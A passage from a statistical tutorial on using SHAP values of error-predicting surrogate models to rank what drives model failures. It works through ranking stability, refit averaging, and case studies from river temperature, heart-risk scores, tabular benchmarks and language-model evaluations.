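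A feature's rank can still be uncertain when its interval excludes zero. In Gnasso's analysis of California house prices, all eight features scored significantly above zero. Latitude scored 1.70 and longitude 1.66 (in billions of squared dollars), with standard errors of 0.10 and 0.07. If the two estimates are independent, the gap of 0.04 has a standard error of about 0.12, so the data don't show which feature ranks higher.

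### When a property with zero SHAP still matters

Analysts often discard features with small mean absolute SHAP values. According to *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025), this is safe if the feature doesn't affect the function's output on inputs that the data can contain. Marginal SHAP can miss such an effect.

Suppose a text's word count and character count are each either high or low, and in real texts they always match. Half of the texts have rare words, regardless of length. Rare words add 1 minute to the surrogate's predicted error when the counts match and subtract 5 minutes when they don't. For a real text with rare words, the SHAP value of rarity is a weighted average of the changes in predicted error from adding rarity to each of the four subsets of the other two features.

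| Known before rarity | Weight | What rarity adds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | +0.5 |
| Word count | 1/6 | −1.0 |
| Character count | 1/6 | −1.0 |
| Both counts | 1/3 | +0.5 |

The weighted average is exactly zero, and it is also zero for texts with common words. Rarity therefore ranks last, even though it changes the predicted error of every real text by a minute. In practice, effects would cancel exactly only by coincidence, but they can still partly cancel. A safer way to test a property's importance is to refit the surrogate without it and compare the held-out R² of the two fits.

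### What different repetitions measure

An analyst can test how stable a ranking is by repeating different parts of the work, and repeating each part measures a different uncertainty.

| What the analyst repeats | What stays fixed | What the variation shows |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, with new background rows | Network, errors and surrogate | Sampling error in the SHAP values |
| The surrogate's fit, with new seeds | Network, inputs and errors | Arbitrary choices in the fitting |
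| The surrogate's fit, on resampled inputs | Network | How a different sample of inputs might change the ranking |
| The network's training | Inputs | Whether the ranking is particular to one trained copy |

Caraker and colleagues compared several of these on a breast cancer data set with 30 features, which form 435 pairs. They called a pair unstable if its two features appeared in their less common order in more than 10% of the repetitions. When they recomputed one neural network's SHAP values 20 times, drawing new background rows each time, 11% of the pairs were unstable with 50 rows and 4% with 200. When they trained 20 networks from different starting weights, 87% of the pairs were unstable. The SHAP values described the diagnostic networks themselves, not their errors, but the same comparison would work for an error surrogate.

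Some of the variation between repeated fits can come from how the data are split. In the main XGBoost experiment on these data, each new seed also changed which rows went into the training and test sets, and 162 pairs were unstable. With both sets fixed, 102 pairs were unstable.

A separate XGBoost comparison found 67 unstable pairs when only the seed changed and 45 when only the training rows changed. This doesn't mean that the choice of data matters less than the seed, because each set of training rows was a random 80% of the same data, so the sets overlapped heavily. For a simple average of N independent values with variance σ², the calculation is:

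- Variance between new samples of size N: σ²/N
- Variance between 80% subsamples of one sample: (σ²/0.8N) × (1 − 0.8) = 0.25σ²/N

The standard deviation across subsamples is therefore only half what it would be across new datasets. SHAP rankings aren't simple averages, but overlap between subsamples also makes them vary less. A bootstrap, which draws N rows with replacement, estimates the variance of an average about correctly. If each input has several rows, for example because several language models answered it, the analyst should resample whole inputs. As before, the train-test split must keep all copies of an input together.

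Retraining the network changes its errors, so testing a claim about a type of network requires retraining. This is unnecessary if the claim is only about one deployed network. Averaging over trained copies, as in the river-temperature study, reduces the variation from retraining but doesn't show how large it is.

### The survey of 77 data sets

In their survey, Caraker and colleagues varied only the seed. For each public data set, they trained 20 XGBoost models in which every tree used a random 80% of the rows and features, then computed mean absolute SHAP on the same sample of up to 500 rows. They counted a data set as unstable if any two features with a correlation above 0.5 appeared in their less common order in at least 3 of the 20 models.

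Of the 77 data sets, 71 had correlated pairs and 52 (68%) were unstable. The unstable share was 35% for data sets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more. A further test on eight data sets used three combinations of tree depth, learning rate and number of trees, and each combination gave unstable results on four to six of the eight.

Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 models can easily miss an unstable pair. If a pair's less common order has a true frequency of 10%, that order appears in at least 3 of 20 models only 32% of the time. But an order with a true frequency of 5% still has a 7.5% chance of appearing in at least 3 models, and one such pair is enough for a data set to count as unstable. With 30 independent pairs like that, the chance that at least one meets the threshold is about 90%. The true share could therefore be higher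 or lower than 68%.

The result also shows little about how much of each ranking is unstable. In simulated data with four groups of five features, correlated at 0.9 within each group, two features from the same group swapped order in 48% of comparisons between fits, while two from different groups did so in fewer than 2%. An error ranking could likewise place length measures consistently as a group, but vary in which of them comes first.

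Error rankings may be less stable when failures are rare. In another of Caraker and colleagues' simulations, 7 of 20 correlated pairs were unstable when the two outcomes were equally common, and all 20 were unstable when one outcome was five times as common as the other. An error surrogate's target has this same imbalance when the network is right five times out of six.

### Averaging over refits

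Caraker and colleagues' remedy is DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), which fits many models independently and averages each feature's mean absolute SHAP value over them. A fuller version also restricts which features each model may use and selects models that differ from one another. Caraker and colleagues say that averaging over models trained with different random seeds is enough if the aim is only a stable ranking.

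The same refits test whether two properties really differ. Suppose five refits of the reading-time surrogate give these mean absolute SHAP values.

| Refit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Rarity | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Difference | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

DASH ranks length first, by 2.0 to 1.7. The differences have a standard deviation of 0.49, and the pairwise Z-test divides their average by its standard error:

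Z = 0.3 / (0.49 / √5) ≈ 1.4

This value is below Caraker and colleagues' threshold of 1.96, so the analyst should report a tie. With only five refits, that threshold is too lenient, and an analyst using it would call about 12% of truly equal pairs different instead of the intended 5%. Student's t, the standard correction for small samples, raises the threshold to 2.78.

The number of refits needed follows from the earlier formula for the chance that one refit reverses the usual order, Φ(−Δ/σ). Averaging over M refits leaves the mean difference Δ unchanged but divides its standard deviation σ by √M, so the chance becomes Φ(−Δ√M/σ). For that chance to be 5%, Δ√M/σ must be 1.645, and squaring gives:

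M = 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

In the example, this is 2.71 × 0.24 / 0.09 ≈ 7.2, or 8 refits. But five refits give only a rough estimate of Δ. If the true difference were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the analyst would need about 65 refits.

Single refits can disagree about the order of two properties even when Z is significant. With 25 refits and a Z of exactly 1.96, the formula implies that about 35% of single refits put the two properties in the opposite order. Caraker and colleagues' diagnostic guide gives 2.5%, but that is the figure for an average of 25 refits.

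In their simulations, averaging 25 models reduced reversals between correlated features from 16–19% to 3–4%. As they expected, resampling the rows used for SHAP within a single model didn't help, because it leaves the model unchanged. Ranking only the pairs whose confidence intervals didn't overlap reduced reversals to 0.2–3.1%, but left nearly half the pairs unranked.

Real data can need far more refits. The least stable pair in the breast cancer data was two measures of cell size with a correlation of 0.98. Their reversal rate was 45% for single models and still 30% for averages of 25. It was zero for averages of 50, but probably only because there were just 50 models, so every average of 50 was the same. The formula predicts a rate of 14% for averages of 50 new models, and that reaching 5% would take about 120.

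If two properties are exactly equal, no number of refits can settle their order. DASH's average over the refits will almost always put one slightly ahead by chance, so the analyst has to use the test to declare a tie.

Averaging the scores over refits also doesn't remove the noise in absolute values described earlier, so the useless property would still score 0.08 after 25 refits. An analyst can reduce this noise by averaging the signed SHAP values for each input over the refits before taking absolute values. If the noise is independent between refits, the score falls to 0.016. Because SHAP is linear, the averaged signed values are also the correct marginal SHAP values for the average of the 25 surrogates.

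More seeds also can't make up for a small sample of inputs. If the seeds are independent, the variance of the averaged difference is:

variance from the choice of inputs + (variance from the seed) / M

Suppose the true difference is 0.02, with standard deviations of 0.05 from the choice of inputs and 0.04 from the seed. If the sample of inputs shows a difference of 0.02, Z is about 5 with 100 refits, which looks conclusive. But a new sample of inputs would reverse the order about a third of the time. To include this uncertainty, the analyst should bootstrap the inputs and use the spread of the bootstrap results as the standard error, without dividing by √M.

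### Testing after sorting

An analyst who sorts the list and then tests the gaps that stand out chooses the tests after seeing the data. Suppose ten properties have the same true importance and their estimates are independent and equally precise. On average, the highest and lowest estimates will be 3.1 standard errors apart, which is 2.2 times the standard error of a difference between two estimates. Testing the difference between those two with a threshold of 1.96 would therefore often give a significant result even though the true importances are equal.

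*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) cites work on selective inference, which corrects for choosing what to test after seeing the data. A simple, cautious correction is to allow for all 45 possible pairs, which raises the threshold from 1.96 to about 3.3. The analyst can instead choose the pair using half of the inputs and test it on the other half.

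### Agreement between types of surrogate

Refitting one type of surrogate can't reveal a bias that the whole type shares, so a second type is worth fitting too. Lin and Fukuyama's three types of model ranked the same two features highest, but such agreement is less likely when features are correlated. Caraker and colleagues argue that random forests, unlike boosted trees, should divide credit about equally between interchangeable features. They didn't test the claim about forests, but if it is right, a forest and a boosted model could divide credit between word count and character count differently even if both are perfectly stable.

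*Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* compares the explanations from several types of surrogate and reports discrepancies between the surrogates. Its two cases are a simulator for designing a hybrid-electric aircraft and a simulation of urban segregation. When surrogates of a simulator differ, researchers can run the simulator at the inputs where they differ to see which is right. To do the same, an error analyst must find or write new inputs with known answers and run the network on them.

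### Rankings that are stable and wrong

A ranking can pass every test of stability and still be wrong. Suppose a network's error depends only on how rare the words are, but half the variance in the analyst's measure of rarity is random measurement error. Length has no effect on the network's error, but it correlates at 0.8 with true rarity, and the analyst measures it exactly.

With unlimited data, the best linear surrogate gives the rarity measure a weight of 0.26 and length a weight of 0.59 (with true rarity and length both scaled to a standard deviation of 1). The standard deviations of their marginal SHAP values are 0.37 and 0.59, so length ranks first. The surrogate explains 74% of the variance in the error, which most analysts would consider an excellent fit. New seeds, new samples of inputs and new copies of the network would give the same order, as long as each copy's error depended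 only on rarity. To discover that this ranking is wrong, the analyst would need a better measure of rarity, or would have to change the length of the texts while keeping their words equally rare and run the network again.

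## Observational studies of prediction models in science and medicine

Scientists who study rivers, storms or patients usually can't change the property that ranks highest in an error analysis, so they compare existing cases instead. They can't move a dam, for example, to see whether a network then predicts the river's temperature better. In these comparisons, a property can rank highly because it causes errors, because it accompanies something else that does, or because the outcome is harder to predict wherever the property occurs.

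### River temperatures, dams and groundwater

Willard and Varadharajan (2024) studied temperature predictions for rivers that have no monitoring station, so it matters which kinds of river the network gets wrong. They removed redundant attributes, leaving 14 of 274, and used XGBoost to predict the network's error at the 580 test sites from those 14. Nearness to dams ranked first with an average SHAP score of 0.16, followed by days with precipitation at 0.12.

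The main text doesn't specify whether the surrogate's R² of 0.19 comes from held-out sites, which matters with so few rows. In a linear regression, 14 attributes unrelated to the error would still reach an R² of about 14/579 = 0.02 on the sites used for fitting. Selecting the 14 that best fit those same sites from 274 unrelated attributes would raise this to about 0.13, and boosted trees can fit noise more closely than a straight line can. An R² of 0.19 would be evidence of a weak but real relation between the catchment and the error if it came from held-out sites, but very little evidence if it came from the training sites. Willard, Ciulla and colleagues (2024) published the code and outputs, including the error analysis, in *Dataset for "Evaluating Deep Learning Approaches for Predictions in Unmonitored Basins"*, so other researchers could refit the surrogate with some sites held out.

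Willard and Varadharajan also grouped the sites by the physical process that controls the water temperature, without using the surrogate. The median error was 2.00 °C at sites fed by deep groundwater and 1.55 °C at sites affected by dams. Errors were smaller where the weather controls the temperature. Deep groundwater stays at nearly the same temperature all year, so it cools a river in summer and warms it in winter, which makes the weather a poorer predictor of the river's temperature.

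Both analyses link dams to larger errors, but the largest errors occur at sites fed by deep groundwater, which the SHAP ranking would not suggest. This mismatch may have more than one cause.

The simplest explanation is that deep-groundwater sites were rare, making up only 7.8% of the total. By the prevalence formula, a yes/no property that rare must add about 3.5 times as much error as one present at half the sites to get the same SHAP score.

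The surrogate may also have lacked a good measure of groundwater. Rahmani, Shen and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Deep learning approaches for improving prediction of daily stream temperature* that the inputs to their LSTM did not adequately describe some influential processes, and gave geology and wetland cover as examples. If the 14 attributes have the same gap, SHAP can't rank groundwater, and groundwater's effect is either left unexplained or attributed to correlated attributes.

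The low R² is consistent with an omission like this, since the surrogate leaves 81% of the variance in the error unexplained. But groundwater can't account for most of that. Even if deep groundwater raised a site's error by a full standard deviation, the difference between the 7.8% of sites with it and the rest would explain only 0.078 × 0.922 = 7.2% of the variance. A better surrogate that captured the remaining variance could rank the top attributes differently.

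A fairly easy test would be to add the groundwater class as a fifteenth property and refit. If the held-out R² rises, the other attributes had not fully captured the effect of groundwater. If the class also has a large effect size but a small mean absolute SHAP value, its rarity would have kept it off the top of the list even if it had been included from the start. If the R² doesn't change, the existing attributes probably already account for the larger errors at those sites, or the sample is too small to tell.

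Air temperature was the network's most important input, with a permutation importance of 3.97 °C. Daily air temperature can't appear in the error ranking because the surrogate's only inputs are fixed attributes of each catchment.

### Lightning in a physical simulation

Silva and colleagues had already used the same design in their lightning study, applying it to NASA's GEOS model. GEOS is not a neural network and simulates the Earth system largely from physical equations. Using SHAP, they found that its lightning errors were strongly linked to convection (the rising of warm, moist air that builds thunderstorms) and to characteristics of the land surface. They describe the error predictions as effective, but their abstract gives no accuracy figure.

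A ranking like this is easier to act on for a simulation than for a neural network. The simulation calculates convection in an identifiable part of its program, so a scientist who sees convection at the top of the list knows which code to examine first, whereas a neural network usually has no separate part for convection.

The code may still be fine even though convection tops the error ranking. Lightning hardly ever occurs without convection, so almost any model will be right about calm air. Suppose lightning occurs in 0.1% of calm cases and 40% of convective ones, and that nothing else helps to predict it. The best possible yes/no forecast is then always "no", which is wrong at those same rates, so convection would top its error ranking too.

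### Where a heart-risk score separates patients poorly

*Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional* (Ren, Győrffy-Kerekes and colleagues, 2026) examines PREVENT, a set of regression equations that US guidelines use to estimate a person's risk of cardiovascular disease. Researchers often judge a risk score by its AUC, the chance that a random person who had the disease has a higher score than a random person who did not. The AUC is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. Since the AUC compares pairs of people, no single patient has an AUC that a surrogate could predict. The study deals with this problem, which also arises with neural networks.

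Ren and colleagues therefore define a local AUC for each person. It uses every pair of participants in which one, k, died of cardiovascular disease and the other, l, did not, and it gives more weight to pairs in which both resemble the person in question:

local AUC = Σ wₖwₗ × (1 if k has the higher predicted risk, ½ if they tie, 0 otherwise) / Σ wₖwₗ

Each weight w is (1 − d)¹⁵, where d is the average difference between two people across all measured characteristics, each scaled from 0 to 1. A participant with d = 0.05 has a weight of 0.46, and one with d = 0.2 has a weight of 0.035, so the local AUC depends mostly on close matches. If everyone has the same weight, the local AUC equals the ordinary AUC.

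The data came from a US health survey with 17,748 participants, 756 of whom died of cardiovascular disease. An XGBoost model predicted the local AUC, converted to log-odds, from the participants' characteristics and reached an R² of 0.97 on the test set.

That figure isn't comparable with the 0.19 for rivers, although it looks far better. A local AUC is an average over similar people, which removes most of the unpredictable variation between individuals. The surrogate receives the same characteristics that define who is similar, so the target changes smoothly with its inputs. Neighbours' averages also include many of the same deaths, so a chance pattern among those deaths becomes part of the target, and the surrogate can learn it as easily as a real one.

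A better check is to split people into two halves by the surrogate's predictions and calculate the ordinary AUC in each half. Ren and colleagues did this with the US test set and with 355,122 people in the UK Biobank, a separate study.

| | Half with higher predicted local AUC | Half with lower predicted local AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the US test set | 37 of 2,663 | 190 of 2,663 |
| AUC in the US test set (95% interval) | 0.88 (0.82–0.93) | 0.78 or 0.73 (0.69–0.77) |
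| AUC in the UK Biobank (95% interval) | 0.76 (0.74–0.78) | 0.71 (0.70–0.72) |

The paper gives two values for the lower half in the US data, 0.78 in the results and 0.73 in the discussion. Only 0.73 falls inside the stated interval, so it is probably correct. With that value, the gap between the halves shrinks from 0.15 in the US to 0.05 in Britain but stays in the same direction, which is decent evidence that the surrogate found something real.

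This validation tests all the properties together, so it can't show that they are in the right order. The paper's abstract lists education, age, sex, current smoking and hypertension as the most important characteristics, whereas the SHAP plot in the results begins with age, sex, blood-pressure medication, current smoking and statin use. Hypertension and blood-pressure medication are closely related, so one could have replaced the other between two fits, but that wouldn't explain why education is missing from the second list. The ranking is also a poor basis for treatment advice, because people who take blood-pressure drugs differ from other people in many ways, and the drugs may have no effect on how well the score works.

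A low local AUC does not necessarily mean the score is flawed. Ren and colleagues simulated data in which no other score could order people better, and their surrogate still split them into one half with an AUC of 0.69 and another with 0.88. The half with the lower AUC consisted of people with middling values, where those with and without the disease overlap most.

The AUC also depends on how varied a group's risks are. For example, suppose half the people in one group have a 1% risk and half have a 20% risk, while in another group half have a 9% risk and half have a 12% risk. The average risk is 10.5% in both groups. A score that equals each person's true risk has an AUC of 0.75 in the varied group and 0.54 in the more uniform one. Any property that is more common in the more uniform group would therefore appear to make the score worse.

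Ren and colleagues calculate what the AUC would be if all the predicted risks were correct, and compare it with the observed AUC. If the observed value is clearly lower and the group's predicted risks vary enough, the score is wrong for those people, and refitting it should help. If the two values match, refitting on the same measurements won't help. Either the score needs new information, such as another blood test, or the group is too uniform for anyone to rank its members well. This comparison serves the same purpose for AUC as subtracting the noise variance does for squared error, and it would work equally well for a neural network that predicts risks.

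They also ran a negative control by training the surrogate on properties that were pure noise. The two halves selected using this surrogate had overlapping performance, as expected.

### A search for what separates networks from trees

Neural networks do best on some tabular data sets and tree ensembles on others, and researchers have long looked for properties of the data that explain the difference. In a 2023 study of 176 data sets, McElfresh and colleagues reported that the performance gap was related to the size and irregularity of the data. Tschalzev and colleagues later found that conclusions of this kind no longer held under better test procedures.

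Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, repeated the search on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 hand-selected data sets. For every train-test split of a data set, they chose the best network and the best tree model on validation data and subtracted one test error from the other. They scaled errors so that 0 matches the best method on that split and 1 means the median method or worse. The target is the average difference over the splits, so it compares models rather than measuring one network's error, and each row is a whole data set.

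Herre and colleagues first correlated the gap with each property separately. The ten strongest correlations all had p-values below 0.05. But with 277 properties, the number used in the prediction test described below, about 14 would pass that threshold by chance. They therefore controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. Accepting even the strongest property would have meant tolerating a rate of about 87%, far above the 5% limit.

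They then tested whether the properties could predict the gap. They left out one data set at a time, trained a model on the other 50, and compared it with a baseline that used no properties.

| Information used | Average miss in the size of the gap | Correct about which side wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.191 | 54.9% |
| Five basic properties, such as size | 0.207 | 47.1% |
| 277 other properties | 0.210 | 47.1% |
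| All 282 properties | 0.208 | 49.0% |

Every set of properties did worse than the baseline, although the confidence intervals overlap widely.

Herre and colleagues did not use SHAP, but a SHAP plot of a surrogate fitted to these data would still have shown a ranking. With 51 data sets and 277 independent properties unrelated to the gap, the strongest correlation would still be about 0.43 on average. The strongest one Herre and colleagues found was 0.39 in absolute value. A linear surrogate that used only the property with the 0.43 correlation would have an R² of 0.43² ≈ 0.18 on the data sets it was fitted to. The property's mean absolute SHAP value would be about a third of the gap's standard deviation, large enough to look meaningful on a plot. On new data sets, the same surrogate would have an R² of about −0.18. SHAP divides up a surrogate's predictions whether or not they are accurate,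 so if the surrogate used several such properties, SHAP would rank them all.

The negative result also has limits. With 277 properties and about 50 data sets, a relation is significant after the correction only if its sample correlation is at least about 0.5. A true correlation of 0.4 would reach that threshold only about one time in five. Herre and colleagues accept that there may be too few data sets, and they don't claim that no relation exists.

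Herre and colleagues found one useful property when they compared two networks, TabICLv2 and TabPFN-2.6. Both are tabular foundation models, which are trained in advance on many tables so that they can make predictions for a new table without further training. How well the columns of a table predict one another was related to which network did better. Using this property alone, the predictor correctly predicted the better network on 76.5% of the left-out data sets, against 51.0% for the baseline. Herre and colleagues note that the 76.5% is somewhat inflated because they had chosen the property using all the data sets, including the ones they later left out.

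A larger study, *TABRELIBENCH* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), suggests why gaps between models are so hard to predict. It tested tabular foundation models on 160 classification and 81 regression data sets, and split each result into a part shared by the models and a part specific to one model. Suppose two models usually score 80% and 82%, but score 70% and 74% on a new data set. Their scores are 10 and 8 points lower than usual, so the shared part is −9 points and the individual parts are −1 and +1 points.

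On held-out data sets, properties of the data predicted the part of accuracy and similar measures that was shared across methods fairly well, but almost none of the part specific to each method, even with a more flexible predictor. The strongest warning sign for classification was how often similar rows belong to different classes, which makes a data set hard for almost any model. This measure had a correlation of −0.78 with the typical accuracy across 16 methods.

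A surrogate trained on one network's errors learns both the errors that other networks share and those peculiar to that network. If individual inputs behave as Zhao and colleagues' data sets do, most of the error it can predict is shared. To study what is peculiar to one network, an analyst could run a second network on the same inputs and train the surrogate on the difference between the two networks' errors. The held-out R² will probably be lower, because this target leaves out the shared errors, which are the easiest to predict.

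## Observational studies of language models

A researcher can collect thousands of answers from a language model in a day, far more than the 580 sites in the river study. But many of those answers are to variants of the same question, and many of the measured properties overlap. Either problem can make a ranking of what drives the errors look more certain than it is.

### Four measures of one length

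*PHRBench* tests whether language models recover from a false premise. The researchers used GPT-4o to write false statements to accompany 460 questions in chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming. One such statement was that more branched alcohols boil at higher temperatures. Eighteen models answered each of the 3,900 resulting prompts ten times. A response counts as a recovery if it identifies and corrects the false statement and reaches the right answer.

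The surrogate, an XGBoost model, uses 24 properties of a prompt to predict how likely the prompt is to produce a recovery. Simple rules calculated 15 of these, mostly lengths and counts. GPT-4o scored the other nine, including how clearly the false statement breaks a rule of its field, from 0 to 3. On 647 held-out prompts, the surrogate had an AUC of 0.847.

Its accuracy of 86.3% is less impressive, because recoveries are rare. The paper gives a precision of 0.738 (the share of predicted recoveries that were real), a recall of 0.524 (the share of real recoveries that the surrogate found) and an F1 score of 0.531. These figures are inconsistent, because F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and the harmonic mean of 0.738 and 0.524 is 0.61. Whichever of the three is wrong, the other two and the accuracy imply that recoveries made up 15% to 21% of the test prompts. Always predicting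 "no recovery" would therefore have been right 79% to 85% of the time.

The SHAP ranking begins as follows, with the length of the false statement (11th) added for comparison.

| Property | Mean absolute SHAP | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Total prompt length | 0.0607 | 20.75% |
| Length of the answer options | 0.0257 | 8.78% |
| Question length | 0.0256 | 8.76% |
| Number of entities | 0.0232 | 7.93% |
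| Violation of a rule of the field | 0.0216 | 7.40% |
| Number of contextual dependencies | 0.0213 | 7.27% |
| How localized the error is | 0.0210 | 7.20% |
| Length of the false statement | 0.0099 | 3.40% |

Total prompt length is the sum of the other three lengths, so it adds no information. Suppose a surrogate's prediction changes by the same amount for each added word, and the lengths of the question, the options and the false statement vary independently with standard deviations of 30, 30 and 10 words. If the surrogate uses only the total, SHAP gives the total all the credit. If it uses the three parts instead, its predictions are identical, but SHAP gives the total no credit and ranks the question and the options equal first.

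Trees probably favour total prompt length over the lengths of the prompt's parts. One split on the total separates long prompts from short ones, whereas a tree needs many splits to approximate the total from its parts. The trees in *PHRBench* make at most three splits on any path. The total's large lead therefore doesn't show that it matters more than the length of any one part.

Grouped attribution would give length a single score. *PHRBench* doesn't report that score, but the published averages limit its possible values if the surrogate is roughly additive.

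| How the four SHAP values combine | Grouped score for length |
|---|---|
| They have the same sign for every prompt | 0.122 |
| They vary independently | About 0.07 |
| They cancel as far as possible | 0 |

The length group would still rank first unless its SHAP values cancelled enough to bring its score below 0.0232, the score for the number of entities. It would account for at most 42% of the total. The numbers of entities and contextual dependencies probably also rise with length, and including them would raise that maximum to 57%.

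The researchers found only weak SHAP interactions between properties and took this as a sign that the properties capture "largely complementary aspects" of the prompt. But weak interactions show that the surrogate is close to additive, not that its properties are distinct. For example, a linear surrogate that gives word count and character count a weight of 0.5 each has no interactions, even though the two counts are nearly copies. The largest interaction was in fact between total length and question length.

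Length may also have gained credit because the rules measure it exactly, while GPT-4o's scores from 0 to 3 are coarse and probably noisy, like the badly measured rarity in the earlier example. The length of the options also indicates the question's format, because open-ended questions have none. The researchers warn against reading the SHAP values as causal effects.

### Prompts that share a question

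*PHRBench* pairs each science question with ten false statements and each programming problem with three. It keeps all the prompts from one question on the same side of the train-test split.

Suppose half the variance in recovery rates is between questions and half is between prompts for the same question, and no measured property is really related to recovery. The R² on new questions should then be 0. But if a random split puts 80% of the prompts in the training set, each test prompt has about seven others from its question there. They all share its question length and option length to the word, so the trees can pick them out and predict their average. At best, this gives an R² of:

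0.5² / (0.5 + 0.5/7) = 0.44

SHAP would then rank question length and option length highly, although they only serve as labels for the questions.

A grouped split keeps this memorization from inflating the test score, but the trees can still learn quirks of the training questions, which can affect the ranking. If the split was proportional, the 647 test prompts come from only about 90 questions. The AUC's standard error would be about 0.02 if the prompts were independent, but they aren't, so it is probably larger.

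Leakage is a greater concern in *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (Zhao, Chen and Su, 2026). The paper studies multi-agent systems, in which several copies of a language model exchange drafts before giving an answer. Zhao and colleagues ran five small models from the Llama and Qwen3 families on six benchmarks, using four arrangements of agents and a single agent that revises its own work. The surrogate predicts whether the final answer is right by averaging the predictions of XGBoost and LightGBM. Most of its 245 inputs measure entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens (words or parts of words).

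| Properties | Accuracy, Llama | Accuracy, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, time and token counts of the agents | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| Also the entropy of the same model answering once by itself | 74.5% | 80.7% |
| Also whether that answer was right | 81.2% | 91.6% |

These figures come from five-fold cross-validation, which trains the surrogate on four fifths of the rows and tests it on the rest, repeating this for each fifth. Zhao and colleagues kept the share of right answers equal across the folds, but they describe no grouping by question. The same question can appear with all five models and all five arrangements. If the study recorded one solo answer per model and question, the entropy of that answer is the same in up to five rows and almost uniquely identifies the question. The surrogate could then predict the result in a test row from training rows that contain the same question in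 another arrangement.

They argue that overfitting is unlikely because they have 44,780 rows, or 183 per property, and they cite 10 to 20 per property as the usual minimum. But if every question appears in all 25 combinations, there are only about 1,800 distinct questions, or seven per property. Refitting the surrogate while keeping all rows for a question in the same fold would show how much of the accuracy carries over to new questions.

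Some of the accuracy also comes from how common right answers are. The XGBoost model was 87.6% accurate on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but the systems solved 82% of those problems, so always predicting "right" would be 82% accurate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that very easy and very hard tasks have more distinctive entropy patterns, but a simpler explanation is that outcomes are easier to guess when most of them are the same.

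### When importance methods agree

Zhao and colleagues rank properties by the tree libraries' own importance scores and use SHAP only to find the direction of each property's effect. When solo entropy is included, the length and entropy of the solo answer rank highest for both families. They conclude that an uncertain base model limits what a group of agents can achieve.

Many of the 245 properties are near-copies, such as the mean and the median of the same entropies. To check whether this distorts the ranking, the study compared five measures: random-forest importance, logistic regression coefficients and three statistical measures of association. The property recording whether the model was right by itself ranked first on four of them and third on the other.

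The paper describes the agreement as remarkably consistent, but it does not extend far down the ranking. The five properties with the best average rank across the forest and the logistic regression averaged 1.0, 4.0, 6.5, 23.0 and 23.5. If both methods had the same top five, no average would exceed 5. The comparison also leaves out SHAP.

Even perfect agreement would not settle the question, because the methods can share a weakness. Two of the association measures are the F-statistic and mutual information. For a property and an error that are jointly normal with correlation r, over n rows, they are:

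- F = r²(n − 2) / (1 − r²)
- Mutual information = −½ ln(1 − r²)

Both measures increase with r², so they always rank features in the same order. Suppose errors depend on word count (correlation 0.5) and rarity (correlation 0.4). Character count has no effect of its own, but it correlates at 0.95 with word count and therefore at 0.475 with the error. Both measures rank it above rarity, so we can't tell from their agreement whether character count matters once word count is known.

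A more informative test removed properties one group at a time. A random forest was 86.8% accurate with only 25 properties and 85.9% accurate with all 245. Most of the properties are therefore redundant for prediction, and their ranking matters little.

For a separate causal analysis, Zhao and colleagues removed one property from each pair with a Spearman correlation above 0.85, leaving 28 properties. That cut-off still allows pairs correlated at 0.8, the level at which conditional SHAP assigned substantial credit to an unused property in the earlier example. A cut-off of 0.4 would exclude such pairs, but it would also discard properties that share as little as 16% of their variance with another property.

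They conclude from this analysis that entropy is a cause of wrong answers. However, they didn't change the entropy directly and measure the effect. One of their robustness tests adds a randomly generated common cause, but because it is unrelated to the data, the test can't show how a real common cause would affect the result. Question difficulty is an obvious candidate, since a hard question could raise both the entropy and the chance of a wrong answer.

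### Properties of the input and of the set-up

Almost every property in the multi-agent study describes what the models did, but *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* also includes properties that the researchers chose. It uses 631 answers by German students in economics and medicine that several human raters had already graded. The researchers replaced one rater at a time with a language model and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

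Two gradient-boosted surrogates, fitted with five-fold cross-validation, take the 33 properties as inputs. One predicts alpha after the replacement, and the other predicts whether alpha stayed the same or rose.

| Kind | Examples |
|---|---|
| Input | Task, subject, grading criterion |
| Set-up | Model name, family and size; prompt name, length and style; output format |
| Run | Tokens processed, averaged per task |
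| Construction of the target | Which human rater the model replaced |

None of these describes an individual student's answer, so the surrogate can show which criteria and set-ups are associated with poor agreement, but not which kinds of essay the models misgrade.

The set-up properties have an advantage over the input properties. Different prompts were used to grade the same student answers, so one prompt can't look better merely because it was given easier answers. The comparison isn't fully balanced, though, because the researchers tested six further models only on a task about nudging people to save energy. If the surrogate's data include those tests, the names of these models also identify that task.

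A set-up property can also have a SHAP value of zero simply because it never varied. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, was 0.8 in every test, and a tree can't split on a constant, so the surrogate can't show whether temperature matters. The prompt's name largely determines its length, style and format, just as the model's name determines its family and size. The surrogate's trees can split arbitrarily on either a name or the properties that go with it, so one grouped score for the model and another for the prompt would be easier to interpret.

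The first target partly measures how well the humans agree with each other, because when a model replaces one of three raters, one of the three pairs still consists of two humans. On the energy task, the humans' alpha was 0.680 for whether the student had made a serious attempt, but 0.035 for whether the answer reached a conclusion. The grading criterion could therefore rank first even if every model graded every criterion equally well.

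Predicting whether alpha fell reduces this problem but creates another, because a model can more easily match raters who hardly agree with each other. Alpha didn't fall in 14.6% of the 20,464 cases in the study's overall count, so a surrogate that always predicted a fall would be 85.4% accurate across all of them.

### Importance scores from a random forest

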